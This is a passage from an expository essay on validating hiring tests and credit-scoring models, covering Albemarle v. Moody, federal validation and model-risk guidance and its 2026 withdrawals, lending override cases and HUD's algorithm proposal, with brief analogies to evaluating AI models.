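Albemarle ran a mill with about 650 workers in Roanoke Rapids, North Carolina. Its jobs were grouped into lines of progression, which workers could move up as they gained skill. Until 1964 it reserved the skilled lines for white people. After that it let Black workers transfer if they passed two general tests, the Beta for nonverbal intelligence and the Wonderlic for verbal ability, but few managed to.

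Albemarle set the passing score on the Wonderlic at 18 because that was the national norm. It had not checked whether people who scored 18 did better work at the mill than those who scored 17. White workers already in the skilled lines did not have to pass the tests to keep their jobs, and some in high-ranking positions could not pass them.

Four months before trial, Albemarle hired an industrial psychologist to validate the tests. He spent half a day at the plant and designed a study, which company officials carried out without his supervision. The study covered 105 employees, four of them Black, in ten groups of jobs near the top of the skilled lines. Two supervisors, who did not know the test scores, compared each employee with the others in the group and judged who did the better job. The psychologist then calculated how closely the test scores agreed with the supervisors' rankings.

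His measure was the phi coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1. For a table with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, it is

φ = (*ad* − *bc*) / √[(*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)]

He used the usual 5 percent significance level. The average group had only about ten people, so a test could work well and still fail to reach it. Here is an invented group of ten.

| | Ranked in top half | Ranked in bottom half |
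|---|---|---|
| Passed the test | 4 | 1 |
| Failed the test | 1 | 4 |

The test scores match the supervisors' rankings for eight of the ten workers, and the correlation (φ) is 0.6. But if scores were unrelated to rankings, a table at least this lopsided would still occur by chance about one time in five.

The results were respectable for such small groups. The Beta correlated significantly with the rankings in three of the ten groups, and at least one of the two versions of the Wonderlic did so in seven. Chance alone would be very unlikely to produce seven. But Albemarle required applicants to pass both tests, and the two together gave a significant result in only two groups. The trial judge found the tests job related, but the appeals court disagreed, and the Supreme Court sided with the appeals court.

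### Why the study failed

The Supreme Court compared the study with guidelines from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law. The guidelines drew on the American Psychological Association's standards for validating tests. The Court found four defects in the study.

The study did not cover all the jobs for which Albemarle used the tests. Under the guidelines, an employer could extend a result to other jobs only if there were "no significant differences" between them and the jobs it had studied. Albemarle had grouped the jobs by their place on the job ladder, and nobody had analyzed what skills any of them required, so the company had no basis for claiming that a result for one job applied to another.

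The Court went further and took the "odd patchwork of results" as a sign that the jobs differed, but that inference is doubtful. Even if the Beta had a true correlation of 0.5 with performance in every group, which would be very good for a hiring test, groups of ten would produce a significant result only about a third of the time. Three in ten is therefore roughly to be expected. The study was too small to show whether the jobs were alike or different, and since Albemarle had the burden of proof, that uncertainty counted against it.

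The supervisors' rankings were too vague. The company told supervisors to decide which of two employees "did a better job", irrespective of the jobs the two were doing. One supervisor might have valued speed and another reliability, and nobody could tell whether any of them had applied a consistent standard. A test that correlates with such rankings predicts supervisors' opinions, which may not reflect the quality of the work. Lenders have an easier time because they can define default precisely and look up whether it occurred.

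Most of the jobs in the study were also too senior, because Albemarle gave the tests to people applying for jobs near the bottom of each line of progression. An employer may fairly test for a higher job if most new workers will reach it within a reasonable time. Otherwise it might reject people for lacking skills that they don't need yet or would learn at work. The trial judge had made no findings about how quickly Albemarle's workers moved up.

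Finally, the workers in the study were experienced and nearly all white, while the applicants were younger, mostly inexperienced and in many cases not white. The Court recognized that years of discrimination had left the mill with too few senior Black workers to study separately. The guidelines allowed for such cases, but they treated evidence from other groups as "only provisional" and required a separate study once it became feasible. The own-data rule for bought scorecards works similarly.

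The justices also had doubts about the study because company officials had run it without neutral oversight, just before trial. Courts must examine such studies "with great care", they wrote in a footnote. Albemarle also claimed that it had validated the Beta when it first adopted it in the 1950s, but the company had no record of this, and its officials remembered only the outlines. In another footnote, the Court refused to accept "vague and unsubstantiated hearsay" as proof.

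The Court objected that the psychologist had studied one set of jobs and people while Albemarle was making decisions about another. It did not dispute his arithmetic. A reviewer could raise similar objections to an AI evaluation if the tasks differ from those an attacker would face, or if the participants differ from the people who might misuse the model. The footnote about company control would apply to a developer that tests its own model just before release.

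The Supreme Court sent the case back to the trial judge without forbidding Albemarle to test applicants. It noted that a court may let an employer keep using its tests provisionally while it conducts a new validation study. A test that failed validation could therefore remain in use, just as a scorecard that loses its status under Regulation B can still be used as a judgmental system.

### The 1978 guidelines and their uncertain future

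In 1978 the EEOC and three other federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. If a selection procedure has an adverse impact, the employer must validate it. The definition of a selection procedure is broad enough to cover AI screening tools, according to the National Law Review (2026). The Guidelines recognize three kinds of validation.

| Kind | What the employer must show | Example |
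|---|---|---|
| Criterion-related | People with higher scores do better on important measures of job performance | Sales trainees who score well on a test sell more in their first year |
| Content | The test is a representative sample of important parts of the job | A typing test for a typist |
| Construct | The test measures a characteristic, and that characteristic matters for the job | A test of spatial reasoning for a job that depends on it |

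An employer cannot choose freely among these kinds of evidence. Content evidence suits a typing test, but the Guidelines do not accept it as the main support for an intelligence test, because such a test is not a sample of the work done in any job. Evaluators who have a model attack a practice network are claiming, like an employer who gives a typing test, that the test is a sample of the real work.

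The Guidelines may not last much longer. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that they are unlawful and unconstitutional because they encourage employers to make race-conscious decisions. OPM, the federal government's personnel agency, then removed references to them from its regulations. According to Mondaq, the Justice Department also argued that the Guidelines' validation requirements "radically deviate" from the statute's business-necessity defense, and that courts should presume common selection procedures lawful.

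Former federal employment officials objected that the department had relied on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*. In their view, many years of Supreme Court decisions show that the government can enforce the rules against intentional discrimination alongside those against unequal effects.

Seyfarth reports that the EEOC intends to rescind the interpretive parts of the Guidelines. The agency's proposal had gone to the White House for review by October, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. An agency cannot overturn *Albemarle*, but with repeal, employers and judges would lose the official account of how to conduct a validation study.

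The proposed presumption would matter more than the repeal. Albemarle lost because it had to prove that its tests were related to the work and could not. If the court had presumed that they were, the workers would have had to prove the opposite. Under such a presumption, a company that had never studied its tests might be better off than one whose study had turned out badly.

### Overrides and a cutoff that moved

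Scoring can also go wrong after validation, when people decide what to do with the scores. In September 1999 the Justice Department filed its complaint in *United States v. Deposit Guaranty National Bank*, against a bank based in Jackson, Mississippi, and filed a settlement at the same time.

The bank used scores for about two-thirds of its home improvement loan applications, but its loan officers had broad discretion to overrule them. An officer could reject an applicant who passed (a high-side override) or approve one who failed (a low-side override). Bank examiners found that the officers overrode many scores, applied their criteria inconsistently and kept poor records of their reasons. The bank did too little to monitor the officers.

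From 1995 through 1997, the bank denied 493 of 5,513 applications from white people, or 8.9 percent, and 830 of 2,597 from Black people, or 32.0 percent. The formula given earlier for comparing two shares gives a *z* of about 26, so chance cannot explain the gap. Differences in the applicants' finances might explain some of it, however, and these totals include applications that the bank never scored. The government therefore made a narrower claim about the scored loans. It alleged that Black applicants were at least three times as likely to be turned down as similar white applicants, after allowing for the other factors the bank used.

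Cherry could not make such a comparison, but in this case federal law required the bank to report the race of applicants for home improvement loans. The company that had bought the bank agreed to pay $3 million, according to American Banker's *Fair-Lending Suit Will Cost Tenn. Banking Company $3M*.

The Department of Justice had sued another lender that March, in *United States v. Associates National Bank*. Associates offered a credit card to customers of Unocal gas stations in California, with application forms in English and Spanish. It sorted applicants into five risk levels by credit history and set a minimum score for each. The government alleged that in January 1996 Associates lowered the minimum scores and raised the credit limits for people who used the English form, but not for those who used the Spanish one. It kept the two standards until at least April 1997. Some Spanish-language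 applicants were therefore refused cards with scores that would have qualified them on the English form. Associates later agreed to pay $1.5 million to several hundred people, the Department of Justice reported.

The government did not dispute in either case that the scores predicted repayment. Both lenders settled, so no court ruled on the evidence. Still, the allegations show that validating a score may do little to protect applicants if the lender overrides it or applies different cutoffs to different applicants. AI developers have similar discretion if they can reinterpret a capability threshold after seeing a test result.

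### The effects test after 2026

Intentional discrimination of the kind alleged against Associates is still illegal under the Act, but claims like Cherry's are now much harder to bring. Since July 21, 2026, Regulation B has stated that the Act "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies" to claims of discrimination.

Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* quotes the CFPB's two main reasons for the change. The first is that the Act contains no effects-based language like that in the statutes that courts have read to cover unequal results. The second is that the Federal Reserve Board relied solely on the legislative history when it wrote the effects test into the regulation. KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* reports that the agency therefore concluded that its former view was "not the best interpretation of ECOA". The change also followed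 an April 2025 executive order directing agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their rules and enforcement.

According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), the CFPB received about 64,500 comments and acknowledged that most opposed the change. It still adopted the rule as proposed. The NCLC argues that the Act's ban on discrimination "on the basis of" certain characteristics resembles the language the Supreme Court interpreted in *Griggs*, and that Congress modeled the Act on that approach. Congress has also amended the Act several times since 1977 without removing the effects test.

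Both sides can find support in *Inclusive Communities*, the 2015 decision in which the Supreme Court allowed effects claims under the Fair Housing Act. The Court looked for statutory text that refers to "the consequences of actions and not just to the mindset of actors". This test helps the CFPB if "on the basis of" refers only to motives. But the Court also gave weight to the housing law's purpose and to Congress's response to earlier court decisions, which helps the critics.

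Judges will have to decide for themselves which reading to adopt, because the Supreme Court ended deference to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute in *Loper Bright* (2024). The Court added that an interpretation can be especially useful if the agency adopted it when the law was new and kept to it, which favors the 1977 reading. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) describes it as unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB.

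Two courts may soon have to decide this. Fair housing groups sued in Washington in May, and *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued in federal court in Massachusetts on October 29. The Massachusetts suit challenges all three of the rule's major changes.

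In the meantime, the rule's effect depends on the type of loan. Home buyers can still bring effects claims under the Fair Housing Act, and some state laws allow them for other credit. The rule will probably matter most for credit cards, car loans and personal loans, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026).

A gasoline card is in that group. If Cherry sued under the Act today, she would have to persuade the court to reject the CFPB's reading or prove that Amoco had deliberately used zip codes as a stand-in for race. Under the CFPB's reading, an unequal effect alone would not require Amoco to show that the ratings improved its predictions. The four criteria would not help her either. Unless a state law applied, Amoco could decide for itself whether to check that the ratings worked, because an oil company has no bank examiners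 to ask for the evidence.

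## What bank examiners required, and what they withdrew in 2026

Examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) can ask a national bank for a scorecard, the data behind it and the bank's reports on the scorecard's performance without waiting for a complaint. In 1997 they reported that some banks were misusing their scorecards. The OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), a three-page bulletin with an 11-page appendix of more detailed guidance, lists the problems.

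Regulation B applies its definition only to scorecards that use age, but in the appendix the OCC told banks to demonstrate that all their statistically developed scorecards were valid "as defined in Regulation B". Banks also had to show that a scorecard fit the data used to develop it, and that the people in those data resembled their current customers.

### What examiners found in 1997

Some banks were using scorecards for products, applicants or regions that their developers had not intended. For example, the OCC said, a bank might use a scorecard for business loans under $250,000 to judge applications for $1 million. The OCC accepted that a bank entering a new market may have nothing better than an old scorecard. But it said the bank should first check whether the new applicants resemble the old ones, and should validate the scorecard for the new market before using it there or soon afterward,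 for example within three months. Once the bank has enough results, it should decide whether the market needs its own scorecard. The own-data rule in Regulation B has no such timetable.

Other banks had stopped checking their scorecards properly because their staff lacked the training or their computer systems could not track the results. The OCC wanted written front-end reports, which compare new applicants with the original population, and back-end reports, which show how borrowers have repaid. Banks with many loans should produce these reports at least quarterly, while a small bank might need a year to make enough loans for a valid analysis. This schedule was more definite than the commentary on revalidation, which leaves the interval to professional standards.

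The OCC also recommended a log of every event that might affect lending, which many banks did not keep. Suppose defaults rise a year after a bank advertises to a new group of customers. Without the log, an analyst might blame the scorecard for the effects of the advertisement. A bank can also lose more than it planned when the scorecard is accurate at every score. This happened when banks mailed offers to people within a range of scores and those at the bottom of the range accepted far more often than those at the top.

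A scorecard does little for a bank whose loan officers often override it, so the OCC told banks to set a maximum override rate, record the reason for each override and track how the resulting loans performed. It distinguished overrides based on bank policy, on information missing from the scorecard, and on "gut feeling", and told banks to phase out any that did not prove effective.

It also specified how to calculate the rates. Suppose 8,400 applicants pass a bank's cutoff and 2,000 fail, and loan officers reject 400 who passed and approve 300 who failed. The high-side rate is 400 out of 8,400, or 4.8 percent, and the low-side rate is 300 out of 2,000, or 15 percent. A bank that divided the 300 approvals by all 10,400 applicants would report a low-side rate of only 2.9 percent. Some banks lowered their reported rates by sending everyone who scored between 190 and 210 to a loan officer and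 leaving those decisions out of the count. The OCC called this inappropriate and told them to use 210 as the cutoff when measuring overrides.

Finally, some scorecards included characteristics that might be discriminatory. The OCC would accept a characteristic as justified if it was statistically related to repayment and had an understandable relationship to the individual's creditworthiness. That is easier to prove than the improvement in the whole system's predictions that the judge in *Cherry* asked of Amoco. But the OCC also warned banks against characteristics that barely affect the score yet put a protected group at a statistically significant disadvantage. Zip code ratings worth $2 per applicant might have fallen under that warning.

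### Model risk and effective challenge

By 2000 banks were using models to value securities and manage interest-rate risk as well as to score applicants. The OCC's *Risk Modeling* (2000) reported that some banks had relied on wrong estimates, or read too much into correct ones, and that this had seriously hurt their profits and reputation. It also said that someone independent should review every change to a model's assumptions, because employees could adjust them to hide losses or evade limits on risk.

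In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* replaced that bulletin. Bankers know it by its numbers, SR 11-7 and OCC 2011-12. It defines model risk as "the potential for adverse consequences from decisions based on incorrect or misused model outputs". This risk can arise because a model contains an error, such as a coding mistake, or because a bank uses a sound model for the wrong purpose. Albemarle's hiring tests would be misuse, since the mill gave them for jobs that its study had not covered.

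The guidance relies heavily on "effective challenge", which means critical review by informed, objective people who can get a model changed. These reviewers need the right incentives, enough competence and enough influence. A reviewer whose bonus depends on launching the scorecard on time has a reason to overlook its faults, and a junior reviewer may find faults but be ignored. The agencies proposed to judge independence by results as well as by reporting lines. One sign of influence is a record of models the bank changed because of a reviewer's findings.

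The agencies did not expect a model's users to provide all this criticism, because users have little reason to question a result that favors them. An AI developer is in the same position when its own evaluation finds no dangerous capability. OpenAI tries to provide effective challenge from inside the company through its dissent reports, and some AI companies use outside assessors for the same purpose.

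### One scorecard, three checks

The guidance divides validation into three parts. To see how they fit together, suppose the bank with 10,400 applicants built its own car-loan scorecard from data on loans made through dealers, and scaled it so that each additional 20 points doubles the odds of repayment.

The first part is conceptual soundness, a review of the scorecard's design and the evidence for it. The validator, who did not help build the scorecard, changes one answer at a time to see how the total changes. An applicant who has held a job for 11 months gains 40 points a month later, which quadruples the predicted odds of repayment, more than one extra month could justify. The validator finds only a few dozen people in the file with less than a year in their job, so the developers merge that group with the next one. The validator also learns that the bank plans to accept applications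 online. Because all the data came from dealers, the bank agrees to limit online lending until it has results from online customers.

Ongoing monitoring begins when the bank starts using the scorecard, and it includes checking that the system still works as designed. Suppose that after a software update, the application form records time in a job in months, but the scorecard still treats the number as years. Someone who has worked for two years would then get the points for 24 years, an error that no analysis of the original data could have revealed.

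The bank also compares its scores with those from a credit bureau and investigates large differences. Agreement between the two is only modestly reassuring, since both may depend on the same faulty records.

Loan officers overrode the scorecard to approve 300 people with failing scores. The scorecard predicted 45 defaults in this group, but there were only 20. If the scorecard were accurate for these borrowers, the number would usually fall between 33 and 57. The officers apparently know something that the scorecard leaves out, perhaps that many of these borrowers have large deposits at the bank. In 1997 the OCC mainly treated overrides as a threat to a good scorecard. The 2011 guidance added that if overrides consistently improve the results, the scorecard may need revision.

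The last part, outcomes analysis, compares the scorecard's predictions with what borrowers did. Its main tool is back-testing, which makes that comparison over a period the developers did not use to build the model. The agencies say that testing on accounts set aside during development is not a substitute. Those accounts come from the same years as the rest, so they cannot show whether the pattern has lasted.

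Here are two possible results for the 8,000 loans the bank made to people who passed.

| Score band (2,000 loans each) | Defaults predicted | Usual range from chance | Result A | Result B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 160 | 136–184 | 240 | 170 |
| Second | 80 | 63–97 | 120 | 120 |
| Third | 40 | 28–52 | 60 | 90 |
| Highest | 20 | 11–29 | 30 | 70 |
| Total | 300 | 267–333 | 450 | 450 |

Total defaults are 50% higher than predicted in both cases, but for different reasons. In result A, borrowers at every score have become riskier by the same proportion, and those in the lowest band still default eight times as often as those in the highest. In result B, they default only 2.4 times as often, so the scorecard has lost much of its ability to separate good borrowers from bad.

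The bank should also respond differently to the two results. Using the earlier figures of $100 earned on a good loan and $900 lost on a bad one, the lowest band loses $40,000 in result A, so the bank should raise its cutoff. In result B the same band earns $30,000, and raising the cutoff would give up that profit. The bank instead needs a new scorecard, which the OCC estimated in 1997 could take 12 to 24 months to develop and validate.

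The 1997 appendix described both patterns. In its version of result A, the number of good accounts per bad account at a score of 200 fell from 60 to 30. The OCC still considered such a scorecard a valid predictor because it ranked people correctly. A scorecard can therefore keep its status under Regulation B while the bank's losses rise, which gave examiners reason to look at the losses too.

A bank has to wait two years to fully back-test a scorecard that predicts default within two years. The agencies recommended that banks use early-warning measures until then, such as the share of borrowers who miss one of their first few payments.

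Under the guidance, a bank that lacks the data to back-test a model should pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell senior managers about them and consider other protections, such as restricting the model's use. AI developers also lack the data to back-test their evaluations for the gravest harms. By the agencies' reasoning, they should rely less on those evaluations and more on safeguards.

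### Scorecards that a bank cannot inspect

A vendor may refuse to reveal how its scorecard works. In 2000 the OCC reported that banks that checked vendors' models often found material errors. Some bankers thought they didn't need to check these products because other customers had bought them, which showed that they had "met the market test", but the OCC called this a misconception.

Under the 2011 guidance, banks were to ask the vendor for evidence about the model's design, test results and limitations, and to find out whether the data used to develop it resembled their own customers. A bank that could not see the code had to rely more on sensitivity analysis and comparisons with other models. It could submit the same application twice with one answer changed, as the validator did with time in a job, and see whether the score moved sensibly. It also had to keep checking the model's predictions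 against its own borrowers' results, and to have a plan in case the vendor went out of business.

This went further than the own-data rule because it gave the bank work to do from the start. It only partly solved the problem, because a bank can test only the cases it thinks of. A fault that affects one unusual kind of applicant could go undetected even after many trial applications.

### What examination added to litigation

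Cherry's lawyer had only acceptance rates for a few zip codes and census data for the wrong population, whereas an examiner could ask for the bank's own records and read them before anyone had suffered a loss or hired a lawyer. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2021), a handbook for examiners, devotes about half of its roughly 100 pages to examination procedures and a questionnaire on internal controls.

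Bank examination also helped create evidence of validation. Albemarle said it had validated a test in the 1950s but could produce no record, and it commissioned its validation study four months before trial. A bank that followed the 2011 guidance would have reviewed every model at least once a year, kept a list of its models with the dates of past and planned validations, and documented each model well enough for someone unfamiliar with it to understand it.

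Examiners could respond to a flawed scorecard by degrees, for example by letting a bank keep using it on a narrower group of applicants while the bank fixed the fault. The closing slides of a workshop on the OCC's approach, *Validation of Credit Rating and Scoring Models*, describe validation as "Not a 'pass-fail' test". In court, by contrast, one side wins, and a scorecard either meets Regulation B's definition or does not.

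The two kinds of oversight sometimes worked together. Bank examiners found the inconsistent overrides at Deposit Guaranty, and the Justice Department then sued. Few applicants could have discovered that pattern, because each saw only one decision.

Still, examination could not replace a lawsuit. Examiners following this guidance were concerned mainly with the bank's own losses, and a profitable scorecard can still treat some applicants unfairly. Examination reports are confidential, so the public cannot tell how often examiners forced a bank to change a scorecard. Applicants who had been turned away because of a bad scorecard received nothing from an examination. The OCC's examiners also had no authority over a lender like Amoco.

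### The revision of April 17, 2026

On April 17, 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) withdrew most of this material. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), or Bulletin 2026-13, rescinded the 1997 bulletin and its appendix, the 2011 guidance, the handbook for examiners and a 2021 statement on models that detect money laundering. The Federal Reserve withdrew its own copies of the 2011 and 2021 documents in *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2.

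The new text, in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, is much shorter.

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | All, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Periodic review | At least once a year | No set interval |
| Who validates | Generally people with no part in building or using the model | No general rule; the rigor of the review matters more than the organization chart |
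| Overrides | Bank tracks the reasons and results | Not mentioned |
| Back-testing | Described in detail | One possible form of outcomes analysis |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The agencies kept the main ideas. Validation still has the same three parts, and effective challenge still requires expertise, standing and "sufficient independence". Banks should still understand the models they buy and compare the models' outputs with real results. They should generally validate a model before its first use, although an urgent business need can justify using it sooner with extra controls.

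The larger change is that, under the new guidance, "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote adds that the agencies may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) states only that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism, which fits better with the footnote than the unqualified sentence does.

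Suppose an examiner finds that a large bank has not validated its car loan scorecard for four years. Under the old guidance, the examiner could criticize the bank for that alone. Now the examiner has to show that the neglect broke a law or was unsafe or unsound. The examiner could cite the OCC, which in 2000 called the use of unvalidated models to manage a bank's risks "potentially an unsafe and unsound practice", but the argument would be harder to make before the bank had lost any money.

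Regulation B did not change. A bank that scores age must still meet the four criteria, and an examiner can still treat a failure as a violation of law. The expectation that a scorecard that ignores age would also meet them came from the 1997 appendix, which no longer applies. Such a scorecard may not count as a "model" under the new guidance, which covers only "complex" methods and excludes simple arithmetic. Its status is unclear because the lender only adds up points, but the scorecard's design depends on statistics.

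### The agencies' reasons and the critics' worries

The agencies said the revision reflected 15 years of supervisory experience, comments from banks and advances in modeling. They wanted banks to put more effort into the models that mattered most. According to Davis Polk, a law firm, examiners had long treated the 2011 guidance as if it were law, and many people considered it too prescriptive and unclear on important points. *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, reports complaints that this was especially true at community banks. The OCC had already told those banks they did not have to validate every model annually.

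That complaint is fair, because a bank with three simple scorecards and few defaults learns little from repeating a full validation every 12 months. But the agencies could have exempted small banks and low-risk models without also promising not to criticize large banks for ignoring the guidance.

Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap their recent limits on supervisory criticism. The senator's concern, which went beyond model guidance, was that the limits could keep examiners from staying ahead of risks that AI is making worse.

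Others worried about the exclusion of generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which acts on its own. The agencies called these technologies "novel and rapidly evolving" and left each bank to choose suitable controls under its general risk management. They also planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI. In *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, Stanley (2026) argued that banks must still confront the risks even if regulators consider definitive guidance impractical. Harker (2026), a former president of the Philadelphia Federal Reserve, was more hopeful in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners could use tools they already had.

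Supervisors soon began to fill the gap. In September the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79 percent of US banks, published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examining AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). In early November the OCC (2026) issued a framework for its own examiners. It covers AI, which the agency now calls "Super Intelligence" under an October executive order, and applies mostly to generative and agentic systems.

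The OCC framework bases the strength of controls on the harm a system could do, rather than on how advanced it is. A simple program that can initiate payments may need more supervision than a sophisticated one that only drafts internal documents. The framework's 16 components include testing, performance monitoring and independent challenge, so it applies much of the 2011 approach to the technology that the April guidance left out. But Newsroom America describes the framework as a resource for examiners rather than new expectations for banks. An examiner may therefore ask how a bank tested an AI agent, but the framework does not require the bank to have tested it.

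## Two earlier borrowings of the standard: card issuers' income estimates and a housing proposal

Federal agencies have used Regulation B's phrase for other purposes at least twice. In 2010 the Federal Reserve Board let credit card issuers estimate customers' incomes with "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" models. In 2019 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed to protect companies from some discrimination claims if a neutral expert had found their algorithm statistically sound. Both agencies borrowed the phrase without the four criteria that define it.

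### Estimating a cardholder's income

Under the Credit CARD Act of 2009, a card issuer must consider whether a customer can make the required payments before opening an account or raising a credit limit. The Federal Reserve Board put this duty into Regulation Z, which implements the Truth in Lending Act. Many issuers argued that payment history and credit scores predict repayment better than income does. The Board agreed that these factors might be useful, but still required issuers to consider a customer's income or assets, as well as existing debts (Federal Reserve Board, 2010).

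Issuers also objected to having to ask consumers for their income or assets. They said that a shopper applying for a card in a store would have little privacy, and that one who needed a higher limit might abandon the purchase. Regular requests for updated income might also make it easier for scammers to send fake ones. The Board responded by letting issuers get the information elsewhere, including from statistical models. It believed that a sound model "may provide information as valid as a consumer's statement of income or assets". An executive quoted in American Banker's *Issuers Working To Add Income-Estimation Tools To Card-Application Processes* said this ended "a lot of uncertainty and anxiety" among issuers.

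Unlike a credit scorecard, an income model estimates an existing fact that the issuer doesn't know. The two models described in Experian's *Credit CARD Act of 2009*, for example, estimate income from a person's credit report. Someone who has made the payments on a large mortgage for years probably has a good income.

In principle, this makes an income model easier to validate than a scorecard, because an analyst can compare the model's estimates with tax records from a sample of people instead of waiting two years to see who defaults. Experian, a credit bureau, announced in January 2010 that it had developed one of its models from "a deep database of verified income".

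A card issuer that buys such a model may have no comparable database, because Regulation Z doesn't require it to verify what customers tell it. In a 2011 notice on GovInfo, the Board said that verification would be a burden and that it had no evidence of widespread exaggeration by card applicants, unlike in subprime mortgage lending. An issuer that tests the model on its own customers may therefore have only their unverified statements to compare with the estimates. Close agreement would not prove that either was right, which is the same problem Albemarle had with its supervisors' rankings.

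The income the model must estimate has also become harder to observe. In 2011 the Board generally limited issuers to the income of people liable for the debt. The CFPB's *Truth in Lending (Regulation Z)* (2013) then let applicants aged 21 or older count other income they could reasonably expect to use. If a man regularly transfers part of his salary to his partner's account, for instance, the issuer may count that money when she applies for a card, though her tax records might not show it. For applicants under 21, a model may estimate only their own income, which is easier to check.

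### Right on average, wrong for the poorest

An income model can be correct on average and still overestimate the incomes of the people the law is meant to protect. Models that know little about a person tend to guess close to the average. For a model fitted in the usual way, the average estimate for people whose true income is *y* is roughly

*ȳ* + *R*²(*y* − *ȳ*)

where *ȳ* is the average income and *R*² is the share of the variation in income that the model explains. Here is an invented case with four groups of equal size and an *R*² of 0.5.

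| True income | Average estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $35,000 | +$15,000 |
| $40,000 | $45,000 | +$5,000 |
| $60,000 | $55,000 | −$5,000 |
| $80,000 | $65,000 | −$15,000 |
| Average: $50,000 | $50,000 | $0 |

Someone who earns $20,000 a year and pays $1,000 a month toward existing debts spends 60 percent of their income on them. If the model estimates that person's income at $35,000, the share appears to be 34 percent, and an issuer that refuses anyone above 40 percent would approve the card. With an *R*² of 0.9, the average estimate for the poorest group would be $23,000, and the issuer would usually refuse.

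An issuer cannot tell from the Board's phrase which of these models is good enough. The provision, now in the commentary to the CFPB's *§ 1026.51 Ability to Pay*, lets issuers use any sound model that "reasonably estimates" income. It does not define a sound model, set a limit on the model's errors, or require issuers to validate the model on their own customers or recheck it later. Issuers cannot simply apply the definition in Regulation B either, because its first criterion calls for comparing creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants, which would not show whether a model estimates income accurately.

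In practice, regulators may have applied an accuracy test that the rule did not contain. In an undated post, *CARD Act Compliance Still a Challenge*, the scoring company FICO said that regulators had "yet to find" an income estimator accurate enough to comply. FICO had a commercial reason to stress the problem, because it was helping clients gather income information in other ways.

The vagueness does limited damage because an issuer gains little from having a sound model. The model provides only an estimate of the customer's income, which the issuer must still weigh against the customer's debts under written policies. If the model isn't good enough, the issuer can ask the customer about their income.

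### HUD's three defenses for algorithms

HUD's proposal offered companies much more. The Fair Housing Act covers the sale, rental and financing of homes. HUD's 2013 rule under the Act set out an effects test much like the one in *Albemarle*, and both tests let a plaintiff win by proposing a less discriminatory policy.

In August 2019 HUD (2019) proposed to replace that rule, saying that it wanted to follow the Supreme Court's decision in *Inclusive Communities* more closely. If a plaintiff blamed a model for an unequal effect, the company could defeat the claim by proving any one of the following:

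1. The model predicts risk or achieves another valid objective, and its inputs are not substitutes or close proxies for race or another protected characteristic.
2. A recognized third party that determines industry standards produces, maintains or distributes the model, and the company uses it as intended without determining its inputs or methods.
3. A neutral third party has validated the model and found that it is empirically derived, "demonstrably and statistically sound", accurate, and free of close proxies.

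Each of these was a "complete defense", so a plaintiff could no longer win by pointing to a better model. Suppose a landlord screens tenants with a model that rejects twice as many Black applicants as another model that predicts missed rent equally well. Under the 2013 rule, a rejected applicant could argue that the landlord should have used the other model, but under the proposal, the landlord could win with a favorable expert report.

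HUD was responding to companies that wanted a safe harbor for complicated models. It said models could help extend credit to communities that lacked it, and denied creating "a special exemption". In its view, the third defense would let a company prove through a qualified expert that the model had not caused the unequal effect. The plaintiff could reply that the expert was not neutral or that the analysis was incomplete.

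But an expert can validate a model's predictions without measuring its effects on different groups. Data on missed rent can show that the model identifies risky tenants. Someone has to count the rejections to find out whether it rejects more Black applicants than white ones, and HUD's text did not require the expert to do so. Regulation B treated these questions separately at the time, because its commentary still included the warning about the effects test.

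### What the critics found wrong

*Comments to the Department of Housing and Urban Development on Disparate Impact* (Rieke, Koepke and Janardan, 2019), written for Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, made a similar comparison. It pointed out that Regulation B rewards a sound scoring system with permission to consider age directly, whereas HUD was offering something close to blanket immunity.

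They also argued that nobody can detect discriminatory effects by looking only at a model's inputs. Facial recognition, for instance, often works better on white faces because developers trained it mostly on photographs of white men. Inputs that look harmless separately may also have an unequal effect when combined. Here is an extreme, invented example with 100 rental applicants from each of two groups.

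| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Car loan and recent move | 45 | 5 |
| Car loan only | 5 | 45 |
| Recent move only | 5 | 45 |
| Neither | 45 | 5 |

Half of each group has a car loan, and half of each group has moved recently, so neither fact alone indicates an applicant's group. But if people with exactly one of these characteristics miss more rent in the landlord's records, a decision tree might reject them all, which would turn away 10 percent of group A and 90 percent of group B. HUD expected a company using the first defense to examine its model "piece-by-piece" and show that no factor was the cause of the disparity, and this model could pass that examination.

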